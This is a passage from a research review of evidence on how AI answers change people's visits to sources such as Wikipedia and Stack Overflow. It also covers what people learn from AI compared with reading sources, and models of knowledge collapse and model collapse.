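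On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. This provided a better test because households didn't choose the date. Shi and colleagues compared people who had been using ChatGPT without an account with earlier users of Gemini. The first group used ChatGPT more afterwards, with no detectable overall change in how much they searched elsewhere. Among households that had previously searched little, searches fell by 3.7 a week, or 36%. One possible reason for the difference is that heavy searchers more often used a search engine to reach a particular site, such as a social network, which a chatbot's answer can't replace.

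These figures come from the first months of ChatGPT's web search. According to figures OpenAI gave in November 2026, ChatGPT now handles a fifth as many searches as Google, leaving out questions it answers without looking anything up online.

### Wikipedia's lost readers

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen about 8% from the same months of 2024, according to Pew Research Center. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* explains that the Foundation had just improved its detection of bots disguised as people and reclassified the traffic from March to August. If similar bots had been counted as people in 2024, the better detection would account for part of the fall. Marshall Miller of the Foundation attributed the decline to AI search and to people getting information from social platforms.

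Wikipedia may also have been falling behind the internet's growth for longer. Henner (2026), a former chair of the Foundation's board, calculates in the personal essay *Wikipedia at 25* that page views have fallen by 9% since 2016 while the internet has grown by 83%. If both figures are right, nearly all of the absolute fall is recent, but Wikipedia failed to grow with the internet for years before that, and AI answers can't explain this earlier stagnation.

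Some Spanish-speaking Wikipedia editors suspected that Google was penalizing out-of-date articles. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia editors, tested this by comparing the 10% of important articles edited most recently with the 10% that had gone longest without an edit. The recently edited articles kept more of their readers in some languages but barely more in others, so neglect could explain part of the decline in readership in some languages.

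*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) provides the best estimate of the effect of AI. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024 and began doing so in the European Union in 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe. The paper therefore compares visits from search engines to about half a million English articles with visits to the same articles in German, and does the same with French.

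| Edition | Mean monthly search visits per article, December 2023–April 2024 | May–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, matched to German | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English, matched to French | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

If English visits had followed the German trend, they would have fallen to 89.2% of their earlier level. They fell to 84.3%. The estimated effect of overviews is

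0.843 / 0.892 − 1 ≈ −5.5%,

and the French comparison gives −4.8%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan put the loss at about 100 million visits a month. But the German edition lost readers too, without overviews, so they account for only about a third of the English decline. Someone who looked at English Wikipedia alone would have blamed AI for three times as much.

The 5% effect is smaller than the 38% in the experiment, probably partly because most English Wikipedia readers lived outside the United States and Google showed overviews on only some searches in 2024. If the whole drop came from American readers, and they provided 40% of the visits from search, their visits fell by about 14%. Agarwal and Sen point out that the comparison can't rule out some other change that affected English readers more than German ones. For example, chatbots might have spread faster in the United States that year.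 Visits to the different editions had moved closely together before May 2024, so a long-standing difference in trend is less likely.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Lyu and colleagues of popular, recently created Wikipedia articles. After ChatGPT's release, the articles most similar to what ChatGPT would write lost more views than the others. A general change in reading habits, such as a shift towards social media, would not obviously produce that pattern.

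The Wikimedia Foundation (2026) estimates in its draft plan for the coming year that 1.5 billion people read Wikipedia's content on its own sites each month, while about 5 billion consume it in some form. If so, most of Wikipedia's audience gets it secondhand, through chatbots, search summaries and other reuse, usually without seeing the article's references.

### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

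Programmers post questions on Stack Overflow for other programmers to answer. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite two 2024 studies, by Burtch and colleagues and by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, that found less participation and fewer new questions after ChatGPT's launch.

A chatbot is an obvious substitute for a programming forum because it answers immediately and accepts repeat questions. But the number of new questions on a forum can fall for other reasons. Answers accumulate, so fewer people need to post each year. Demand for programmers and the strictness of moderators also change. A sudden drop at ChatGPT's release would be hard to explain by the slow accumulation of answers. If the decline had been under way for years, measuring ChatGPT's effect would require a comparison with similar forums that it affected less.

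The number of new questions also measures something different from page views, since a programmer who reads an old answer doesn't add to the count. When a programmer asks ChatGPT instead of posting, there is no answer for others to read later. The fall in questions is therefore better evidence of how much people write for one another than of how many sources they open.

### Do AI answers match their sources?

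Leaving a source unopened would matter less if the answer always represented it well. *Measuring Google AI Overviews (2026)* explains that Google's overviews come from a version of Gemini that works with Google's ranking system and summarizes web pages, rather than relying on the model's memory alone. Readers can therefore compare each claim with the page it cites.

Suppose an overview tells the woman with high blood pressure that a drug cuts her risk of a stroke by a fifth, and links to a health website. The website may have misreported the trial. Or the website may be right, but the overview may have left out its warning about kidney disease. Or the claim may be true, but the linked page may not mention it. If she opened the link, she could find the missing warning or see that the page doesn't mention the claim, but she would have to open the trial report to find the website's mistake.

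Medical searches give some reason for concern. Chapekis and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hu and colleagues, which found AI overviews on 84% of search pages about baby care and pregnancy. The overviews gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings. Advice for new parents is an unusually sensitive subject, so these findings should not be read as an error rate for AI answers in general.

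*The Rise of AI Search (2026)* describes a large experiment in which adding references to AI search results made people trust the results more, even when the references were wrong or invented. Most readers of AI overviews rarely click the cited sources. They seem to be reassured by the links without checking whether the sources support the answer.

Chatbots that respect sites' blocks on AI crawlers may also have to rely on worse sources. Liu cites studies in which reputable news sites blocked these crawlers several times as often as sites known for misinformation did. Google's overviews largely avoided this problem because, until August 2026, a site couldn't opt out of them without losing some of its search traffic. Before then, when a site ranked in the top ten search results, overviews cited it 40% of the time if it had blocked Google's AI training and 47% of the time if it blocked no AI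 crawlers.

### References to papers that don't exist

Researchers are supposed to have read what they cite, so an invented reference suggests that nobody tried to open the source. Holzwarth and colleagues cite one study from 2023 and two from 2026 (Topaz et al.; Zhao et al.) as evidence that invented references have become more common, and conclude that scientists sometimes fail to check a model's output.

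To find invented references, a checker can search databases of published work for each reference's title, authors and identifier. If the title is real but the year is wrong, a person may have mistyped the year. If nothing matches, the reference may be invented, or it may be an old book or a thesis that the databases don't include. Running the same search on papers from before ChatGPT gives a false positive rate, which researchers can use to correct the count, as with AI detectors.

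The result depends on whether you count references or papers. If one reference in a thousand were invented and every paper had 40 references, about 4% of papers (1 − 0.999⁴⁰) would contain at least one invented reference, assuming the errors are independent. The errors probably cluster, because an author who doesn't check one reference is unlikely to check the others, so fewer papers would be affected.

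Invented references are a useful but incomplete sign of unread sources. An author may have read a paper whose title a chatbot garbled while formatting the bibliography. Perhaps far more often, a model suggests a real paper and the author cites it without opening it, which no database search can detect. Authors also copied references from one another's bibliographies long before chatbots existed.

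### When AI leads people to sources

AI can also send people to pages they wouldn't otherwise have found. Users of an early AI search engine opened newer and less-cited papers, and something similar may be happening elsewhere on the web. Shi and colleagues found that academic, reference and developer sites received a larger share of visits from ChatGPT than of visits from Google. But ChatGPT sends far fewer visits in total. If each use led to at most one visit, a type of site's share of ChatGPT visits would have to be nearly six times its share of Google visits for it to get as many visits per use from ChatGPT as from Google (31.1 / 5.4 ≈ 5.8).

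Reddit seems to have gained from AI search. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which AI overviews increased the number of comments and commenters in Reddit communities. Overviews often cite Reddit even though it doesn't usually rank near the top of ordinary results, so the extra visibility may outweigh the lost clicks.

People who click through from a chatbot may also be more interested in the source itself. The Reuters Institute found that they were more likely than users of search or social media to say they wanted to verify the news or learn who was behind it, and less likely to say they wanted more detail (51%, compared with 59% for search and 60% for social media).

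Since 31 August 2026, any website has been able to opt out of Google's AI Overviews without losing its place in ordinary search, but few have. Liu tracked 14,871 sites that had already blocked some AI crawler and found that Google was still citing more than 99.5% of them a week later. There was no sign of a large departure by mid-November. Liu suggests that sites stay because a citation brings some visits, while leaving gives their place to a competitor. Each site can be better off staying even if all of them would get more visits without overviews, so their staying doesn't show that overviews are good for websites as a group.

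People seldom open search results even when there is no AI overview, which is the strongest reason not to blame AI for everything. In Pew's data, 85% of visits to search pages without an overview led to no click on a result. Even if overviews caused the whole difference between pages with and without them, they changed the outcome of only 7 visits in 100. Some of those people probably saved time. *The Rise of AI Search* reports two randomized experiments in which AI search halved the time people needed for a task, with similar accuracy when the model was right.

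### Opening a page is not reading a primary source

The click experiments count visits to websites, most of which aren't primary sources. A Wikipedia article on a drug and a newspaper story about the drug's trial are both summaries, so an overview that replaces a visit to either one is replacing another summary.

Agarwal and Sen measured how long people stayed on websites, and Shi and colleagues sorted websites by type, but neither study separated original documents from accounts of them. To compare AI reading with primary-source reading directly, researchers would need to give people the same question, with or without an AI answer, and record whether they opened the original document and how much of it they read. Some people would open it only because a chatbot had told them it existed. Among people who would never have opened it anyway, an AI answer might reduce visits to a health website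 without reducing the number who read the trial report.

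## What do people learn from AI answers compared with sources?

People who research a subject through an AI summary seem to learn it less thoroughly than people who read web pages about it. People who let a chatbot solve their practice problems often do worse on later tests. But AI tutors built for teaching have raised test scores in randomized trials, so how much people learn depends a lot on how much of the work they still do themselves.

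The most direct comparison is *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025), which reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. Some looked the subject up on Google and the rest asked ChatGPT, then everyone wrote advice for the friend. People who learned from AI summaries spent less time learning, said they had learned fewer new things and put less thought into their advice, according to *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026). Their advice was also shorter and more similar from person to person.

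To test whether ChatGPT had simply given people worse information than Google, Melumad and Yun had 1,979 people type one query and then showed them all the same facts, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. Those who read the summary still gained shallower knowledge. The result was similar when both groups used Google but only one learned from its AI Overview. In another experiment, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how the writers had done their research. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that the raters found advice from writers who had used AI less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

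Adding links to the AI's answers made little difference. About 800 people took part in an experiment with a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources, and Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports that only about one in four opened any of the links.

Melumad and Yun measured depth through people's own reports, ratings by judges and analysis of the advice, none of which directly tests knowledge. Someone who has read a tidy summary may know as much as anyone else but feel there is little to add. Participants also earned the same regardless of how good their advice was. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people do less with a summary than that they remember less of it.

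The websites were probably summaries themselves, so the experiments compared reading one finished synthesis with putting one together from several pages. Melumad and Yun think deeper knowledge comes from finding sources and fitting them together. If so, a single encyclopedia article should have some of the same drawback as a chatbot's answer.

*More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an earlier experiment with similar results. People who researched a question with a chatbot reported less mental effort than those who used a search engine, and they went into less depth. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* suggests a compromise in which students use AI to clarify a question and find search terms, then check the answer against web pages.

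### When a chatbot solves the practice problems

An exam measures learning more reliably than a page of advice does. *Artificial or Human Intelligence?* (Gao, 2025) summarizes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics classes. One group practised without AI, another had unrestricted access to GPT-4, and a third had GPT Tutor, a version that refused to give solutions. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

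Students with unrestricted GPT-4 did 48% better than the no-AI group on the practice problems but 17% worse on the exam (about 50 points if the no-AI group had averaged 60). Students with GPT Tutor did 127% better than the no-AI group in practice, and their exam results did not differ significantly from that group's. Accuracy explains part of the difference between the two AI groups' practice scores, because GPT Tutor had been given the solutions, while unrestricted GPT-4 got about half the problems wrong.

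When GPT-4 made an error, students' practice scores fell but their exam scores didn't. Practice scores fell even when the error was an arithmetic slip that students should have caught. Students who had studied a faulty solution would probably have repeated its method in the exam, so it seems they copied the answers without learning much from either the correct or the incorrect ones.

Gao also describes an experiment by Lehmann and colleagues in a Python programming course. With access to a chatbot, students covered more topics but understood each one less well. When they could paste its output into their work, they made 42% of their requests for a solution before attempting the problem.

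Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could produce the complete, correct code on request. Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI.

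Engineers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to the trial summary, *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some people spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions for the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the engineers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

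Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users by how they worked:

| How they used the assistant | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 22 min | 65% |
| Handed over the whole task | 19.5 min | 39% |
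| Relied on it more and more as they went along | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 31 min | 24% |

The three best groups scored about as well as the people without AI, or better. But the groups averaged only about four people, who chose how to work. An engineer who is curious about a new library will probably ask more questions about it and do better on a quiz, whatever effect the assistant has. The overall gap of 17 percentage points is more reliable, because Shen and Tamkin assigned access to the assistant at random. They did the study at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and had no commercial reason to exaggerate the harm.

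### Brain activity during essay writing

A small MIT study recorded people's brain activity while they wrote essays. According to the summary in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), those who used a language model had weaker neural connectivity than those who wrote unaided, meaning activity in different parts of the brain was less closely linked. They were also worse at recalling their own essays immediately afterwards.

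The recall result is easy to believe, since people remember less of a text they didn't compose. It matters for learning because it shows that someone can hand in an essay without retaining what it says.

The brain recordings are harder to interpret than the exam and quiz results, and they are weaker evidence of harm to learning. Weaker connectivity during a task may only mean that the task took less effort, as long division presumably does with a calculator. It doesn't show that the brain has changed or that the person will think less well later. Small samples are a particular problem with this kind of data. A recording with 32 electrodes has 496 pairs to compare, and about 25 of them would differ by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so the findings depend heavily on how researchers correct for this. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review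 of 70 studies, lists reduced neural activity among the risks it found.

### AI tutors that improved learning

Other experiments found clear benefits. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised problems from four areas of mathematics with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's help and by 1.85% with none. ChatGPT's help produced larger gains than the human tutors' help in all four areas, but not by enough to rule out chance. With about 23 people for each combination of subject and type of help, the study could easily have missed a real difference, so "equivalent" in the title is a little strong.

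*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI tutors instructed to follow good teaching practice outperformed active learning in a classroom. This is a demanding comparison because students in active learning already solve problems instead of listening to a lecture.

*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combines the results of randomized trials involving students in medicine and related subjects. In 12 trials with 955 participants, personalized learning aids based on language models raised scores on tests of theoretical knowledge by 0.53 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with the aid scored higher than about 70% of students without it.

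The 95% confidence interval for that average runs from 0.13 to 0.94, so there was probably a benefit on average across these trials. But results varied so much between trials that the range predicted for a new one runs from −0.81, a serious harm, to 1.88, an enormous gain. The review rates the certainty of this evidence as very low. A medical school thinking of buying such a tool would learn little from the average about how well that tool works.

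*The calculator analogy* reviews four large meta-analyses from 2025 that also found moderate to large benefits for achievement and knowledge. These averages can mislead if they include work that students did with AI, because the grade then measures the student and the chatbot together. Maier and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of programming studies that separated performance with AI from performance without it. AI made people more productive while they had it, but had no significant effect on what they could do without it.

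### Who does the work

Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when people use an outside aid to reduce mental effort, such as writing down a phone number instead of memorizing it. A chemistry student who uses a calculator has more attention left for the chemistry, but offloading interferes with learning when the aid does the part of the task that the student was supposed to practise.

This explains many of the contradictory results. A student who asks how to begin a problem still has to solve it, unlike one who asks for the answer. Unrestricted GPT-4 allowed both kinds of request, and Maier and colleagues note that most practice conversations with it in the school experiment included at least one request for a solution. GPT Tutor did not provide solutions, and the harm disappeared. Similarly, *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* found that AI mentoring could help disadvantaged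 students regulate their own learning when the AI was not allowed to supply answers.

However, Maier and colleagues cite evidence that refusing to give answers can discourage weaker students and make them more dependent on the system. Students can also get around a refusal by opening an ordinary chatbot. Maier's team therefore tested an assistant that gave complete answers only to people who explicitly asked for them.

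In their experiment, 704 British adults practised arithmetic with fractions, some with an AI assistant, and then solved six new problems without AI. During practice, people with the assistant got 77% of the problems right, compared with 68% for those without it. On the test, they got 62% right and the others got 65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of the people with this basic version ever asked for a complete answer. In an earlier fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, which did find harm, 61% said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers.

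After each problem, some participants also received feedback describing how they had used the assistant and what this meant for their own practice, without telling them what to do next. They asked for fewer complete answers and averaged 66% on the test, compared with 60% for assistant users who didn't get feedback. This put them level with people who had practised without AI. The evidence is modest, since the 95% confidence interval for the effect on test scores just includes zero. Offering more points for doing the work alone made people use the assistant less but didn't improve their test scores.

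People who more often asked for complete answers did worse on the test. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of practice problems on which someone asked for the answer was associated with 32% lower odds of solving a test problem. Much of this could be because people who struggle with fractions ask for more answers. Maier and colleagues adjusted for how confident people felt, but that only partly corrects for this difference.

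The order of work may also matter. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* cites an experiment in which people who began a task alone before getting AI help could show stronger critical thinking if they had enough time. People who had the AI from the start could become anchored to the information and positions it offered.

Chess programs fit this pattern, because a player who asks a program to review a finished game has already chosen every move. Gao cites a study in which such feedback helped players after a loss but harmed them after a win, when they perhaps wanted praise more than correction. Stronger players asked for it more often after losing, so they gained the most. In the Python course, too, students who started out ahead benefited more from the chatbot.

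People can also learn without attempting the problem first, though, if they work to understand the finished answer. The best group of programmers let the AI write the code and then questioned it, and the mathematics help from ChatGPT included worked solutions. But a student who only wants to finish the assignment has no reason to do that work.

Shen and Tamkin argue that engineers who use AI still need to understand code, because they are responsible for the code they approve, even if AI wrote it, and can't find its mistakes without understanding it. Other skills may matter less when people have AI at work, just as accountants can do their jobs without knowing long division. The quiz left out code writing and tested finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts, which are the skills engineers need to check an AI's work. The AI group scored lower on these skills.

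### Mistaking the AI's performance for one's own

People who learn less from AI may not realize it. In the school experiment, students with unrestricted GPT-4 did not recognize that using it had made them do worse on the exam. In the Python course, students with a chatbot were more likely to overestimate their ability. In *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, undergraduates who studied with ChatGPT reported being more engaged but got lower scores than students who used traditional methods.

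*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which people answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a language model. They scored about 3 points above a baseline for the test, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Usually the weakest performers overrate themselves most, a pattern called the Dunning–Kruger effect. With AI, this pattern weakened or disappeared, so the better performers were no longer much better at judging their own results.

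These participants were estimating how well they had done with AI, and their estimates alone don't show that they mistook the AI's contribution for their own ability. Kim, Yu and Yi (2026) argue in *The LLM Fallacy* that people often make this mistake. They define the fallacy as treating work done with a language model as evidence of what one can do alone. A job applicant might list programming as a skill after building a few working scripts with a chatbot, or someone might feel able to write in Portuguese after sending several fluent emails that a model wrote.

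Kim and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. The user and the model produce the text together over many exchanges, so it is hard to remember who contributed what. Fluent writing feels like a sign of competence. The user also can't see the steps the model took, and has done too little of the work to notice how hard it was. People can make this error even when the AI is right, and may be more tempted to make it then.

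This account is plausible, but *The LLM Fallacy* is a conceptual paper with no experiment. A direct test would have people do a task with AI, predict how well they would do without it, and then do the task without it. Maier and colleagues came close to this by asking participants, after they had practised, to predict their test scores. The accuracy of those predictions did not differ significantly between groups. Their assistant gave complete answers only on request, which may have made it easier for people to keep track of what they had done themselves. Web searches can also produce this kind of overconfidence.

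A related question is whether people can judge AI-written information on a subject they don't know well. In *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making*, Li, Chen and Demartini (2026) asked 30 university students, half of them studying chemical or environmental engineering, for their opinions on eight topics. Four topics, such as long-lasting industrial chemicals, required knowledge of chemistry, and the other four, such as a ban on TikTok, did not. The students read five passages on each topic, written by people or AI, and could then change their opinions. They could change them again after seeing labels giving each passage's source, but the researchers had swapped the labels for half of the topics.

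The students changed their minds less often on the chemistry topics. Those without the relevant training had trouble reasoning about the evidence, so they relied on the conclusions in the passages and tended to keep their first opinion. They found passages labelled AI-written just as helpful as those labelled human-written.

With 30 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate preference for either label. Reviewers had checked all the passages for accuracy, so relying on them did no harm, and the experiment doesn't show whether students would have noticed an error. But the students without training had the same difficulty whoever wrote the text, because neither the human source nor the AI version supplied the chemistry they needed to evaluate it.

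### Better models and longer use

Most of these experiments lasted one session, and many tested students and used models that are now old. In an overview of the evidence written for teachers, Microsoft (2025) notes that few studies have looked at school-age children. Some surveys link heavier everyday use of AI with weaker critical thinking, but people who find critical thinking difficult may turn to AI more often.

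Newer models could change the results in either direction. They make far fewer mistakes than the GPT-4 that got half the school problems wrong, so they can explain more reliably. They also give students less reason to learn. Gao's economic model shows this with a simple calculation. Suppose an AI can solve problems up to a certain difficulty and gets each of them right with probability p. A student who learns to solve one of those problems benefits only when the AI would have failed, so

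benefit of learning = 1 − p

for problems within the AI's reach, and 1 for harder ones. At p = 0.5, learning is worth half as much as it would be without AI. At p = 0.99, it is worth a hundredth as much. Students who can get beyond the AI's level keep their full reason to study, and the model predicts a widening gap between them and everyone else.

Nobody has directly tested the gap this argument predicts. The argument assumes that students care only about getting problems solved, but some enjoy the subject. Schools can also restore much of the incentive by giving more weight to exams taken without AI. But AI can now prove theorems that experts couldn't, so very few mathematics students can expect to surpass it.

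The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found that the effect on students did not differ significantly by model version or study length. This is only mildly reassuring, because the versions it compared, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, are both far behind current models, and differences between small, varied studies have to be large to reach significance.

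Evidence from months of use is scarce, and *The calculator analogy* notes that there are no long-term studies of language models in education yet. Maier and colleagues cite a result from medicine, in which experienced doctors who had worked with an AI system for months then found fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without it. That system helps doctors spot growths and doesn't explain anything in words, and a before-and-after comparison can't exclude other changes, such as a different mix of patients. But these doctors had mastered the skill long before they had AI, whereas nearly all the chatbot experiments were on people learning something for the first time.

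## What happens to shared knowledge when people and models both learn from AI text?

A society could come to know less even while each person in it gets better answers. People may stop looking for what AI answers leave out and stop sharing what they find, and language models may lose accuracy and variety by learning from one another's output. Both effects appear in equations and simulations, but nobody has observed either across a whole society. The predictions depend on a few assumptions, only some of which researchers have measured.

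### Cheap answers that leave out rare views

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, pictures everything there is to know about a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with common views in the middle and rare ones in the tails. The curve is only a metaphor, but it allows a simulation. In the default version, 25 people go through 100 rounds of the following steps:

1. Each person pays a price c for a full source, pays δ × c for an AI answer, or does nothing. If δ is 0.8, AI costs 20% less. A full source is a random draw from the whole curve, while an AI answer is a draw from within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle.
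2. The 100 most recent draws, from either source, make up public knowledge. The simulation smooths them into a curve and measures its distance H from the true one. H is 0 if the curves are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.
3. A person whose draw reduces the distance from H₁ to H₂ earns Θ × (H₁ − H₂), where Θ is how much that person gains from new knowledge.
4. Everyone sees what full sources and AI answers earned and updates their estimates of what each is worth. The learning rate η, 0.05 by default, sets how fast.
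5. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and takes the existing public knowledge for everything there is to know. Its sources and AI answers then come from that narrower range.

When AI answers cost as much as full sources, public knowledge ended at a distance of 0.09 from the truth. A 20% discount raised the distance to 0.22 and a 50% discount raised it to 0.40. (Peterson describes the last figure as 3.2 times the first, but it is more than four times.)

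The narrowing partly corrects itself. As rare views disappear from public knowledge, learning from a full source adds more to it and brings a larger reward, so people who notice this go back to full sources. Public knowledge stayed closer to the truth when people updated faster, when the discount was small, or when AI answers covered more of the curve. A cut-off of two standard deviations had very little effect. Without new generations, public knowledge lost some of its tails and then stopped shrinking, since a continuing collapse requires newcomers who don't know what is missing.

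The default AI is also very narrow, because a cut-off at 0.75 standard deviations removes more than 40% of the curve, much more than just the rare views.

*Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) measured what real models leave out. The researchers compared versions of eight families of open models trained only to predict text with versions that had also gone through the later stages of training. They asked each model for solutions to climate change in 64 wordings, repeating each wording 50 times, and sorted the answers into 48 topics.

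The later training made answers more alike. Renewable energy appeared in them much more often, while political change and alternative economic systems appeared less often. Answers about poverty and homelessness included job retraining and universal basic income more often, and reform of landlords' practices less often.

Peter and colleagues say renewable energy became almost 50 times more likely to appear in the larger models' answers, but their figure compares odds, not probabilities. For example, a topic that appears in 20% of answers has odds of 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 45 gives about 11, which means the topic would appear in 92% of answers, less than five times as often.

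This supports Peterson's assumption that AI favours common views, with some reservations. Prompts that ask for the best solution in one sentence leave little room for unusual ones. Later training also removes false and toxic answers, so some narrowing is an improvement. Models also differ in what they omit. Nuclear power became rarer in the open models' answers after later training, but it was much more common in the commercial models' answers, so a person who consulted both would see a wider range of solutions than either offers alone. Peter and colleagues measured what models write, not whether their readers know fewer solutions as a result.

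### Good advice that reduces the effort to learn

AI could also erode shared knowledge without leaving anything out. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, start from the fact that people often learn two things at once. A doctor who works hard on a difficult case learns about that patient and also a little about the disease. Knowing more about the patient helps the doctor directly, while the knowledge about the disease helps every other doctor once colleagues pool what they learned.

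In their economic model, each person chooses an amount of effort e and gets

payoff = k × P(X) + (1 − k) × P(X) × P(Y) − e^α/α.

X is the precision of public knowledge, meaning one divided by its variance, and Y is the precision of what the person knows about their own case. P(X) and P(Y) are the chances that estimates with those precisions are close enough to the truth. The constant k < 1 is the value of general knowledge on its own. The last term is the burden of effort, and α > 1 sets how steeply that burden rises.

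Knowledge of one's own case comes from three places:

Y = y₀ + λ₁ × e + τ,

where y₀ is what the person knew already, λ₁ is how much a unit of effort adds, and τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice. Public knowledge changes from one period to the next according to

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λ₂ × I × e) + Σ².

I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ₂ is how much each unit of their effort adds to the pool, and Σ² is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete.

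Each person contributes too little to shared knowledge (X) to notice, so people make an effort only to improve knowledge of their own case (Y). Accurate AI already provides much of Y, so they make less effort. They then add less new knowledge to X, which falls. A lower X makes Y less useful, because P(X) multiplies P(Y), so people make even less effort.

Whether this can end in total collapse depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. The elasticity is

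ε = 1/(α − 1),

which means that a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by about ε%. Zero public knowledge is a trap, a state that pulls in nearby ones, if ε is above 4 (α below 1.25). If ε is below 4, any positive amount of public knowledge recovers.

The number 4 comes from comparing the effort people make with the effort needed to keep up with a changing world. When X is close to zero, the first is proportional to X^(ε/2) and the second to X². Suppose ε is 6 and X halves. The effort people make falls to an eighth of its former level, but the effort needed falls only to a quarter, so X keeps shrinking. If ε is 2, the effort people make falls only to a half, so X grows back.

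When the elasticity is above 4, the outcome also depends on the AI's accuracy. Below a critical accuracy, society can settle at either a high level of knowledge or zero, depending on how much it knew at the start. Above that accuracy, its knowledge always ends at zero.

Acemoglu and colleagues also find that long-run welfare is highest at a limited level of AI accuracy. (The proof requires y₀ to be at least √2 − 1, or about 0.41.) Beyond that level, the loss of public knowledge outweighs the benefit of better advice. This holds even when ε is below 4. In that case there is no sudden collapse, but welfare still approaches what people would have if they knew nothing as accuracy grows without limit.

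That result depends heavily on the assumption that advice about one's own case is worthless without general knowledge. A doctor who has forgotten how a disease works may be unable to use a precise description of the patient, but the woman with high blood pressure can take the right pill without understanding how it works. If AI correctly tells people what to do, its advice keeps much of its value even when they know very little.

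### Models trained on their own output

Model collapse can occur in something much simpler than a language model. Take a normal distribution, draw 100 numbers from it, and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood. The new centre is the average of the numbers, x̄, and the new variance is

v = (1/100) × Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²,

where the sum runs over the 100 numbers xᵢ. Then draw 100 numbers from the new distribution, fit again, and repeat.

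A sample lies slightly closer to its own average than to the true average, so the expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/100 = 0.99 each round. After 100 rounds, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

Most runs lose more variance than this, because a few runs in which the variance happens to grow raise the average. About half of all runs end with less than 13% of the original variance. The centre also shifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation, so the final distribution is usually both too narrow and in the wrong place. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 would keep the expected variance constant, but half of all runs would still end below about 36% of the original variance, because the loss comes mainly from repeated sampling.

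Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named the problem in 2023 and published their best-known experiments on it in 2024. They repeatedly trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on text from its previous version. In an example that Peterson reprints, the prompt is about the builders of medieval church towers, but by the ninth generation the model was listing jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails.

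Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that models don't collapse if each new one trains on the original data as well as the output of earlier models. If a normal distribution is fitted each round to the original 100 numbers and everything drawn since, round r multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(100r²). These reductions shrink so quickly that the expected variance never falls below 98% of the original.

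*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* tested several remedies on a very simple language model that predicts each word from the two before it. The first version learned from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and each of the next twelve learned from a new mixture of text:

| Training text for each new model | Rare words still in the training text | Growth in perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|
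| Only the previous model's output | 20% | 7.7 times |
| 10% from Darwin | 49% | 2.8 times |
| 30% from Darwin | 75% | 1.6 times |
| 50% from Darwin | 86% | 1.3 times |
| All earlier training text kept | 100% | 1.3 times |
| Only output that resembles human text | 2% | 11.2 times |

The 100% is true by definition, since text that nobody deletes keeps its rare words. The perplexity is more informative, and it shows that keeping all the text prevented most, but not all, of the decline.

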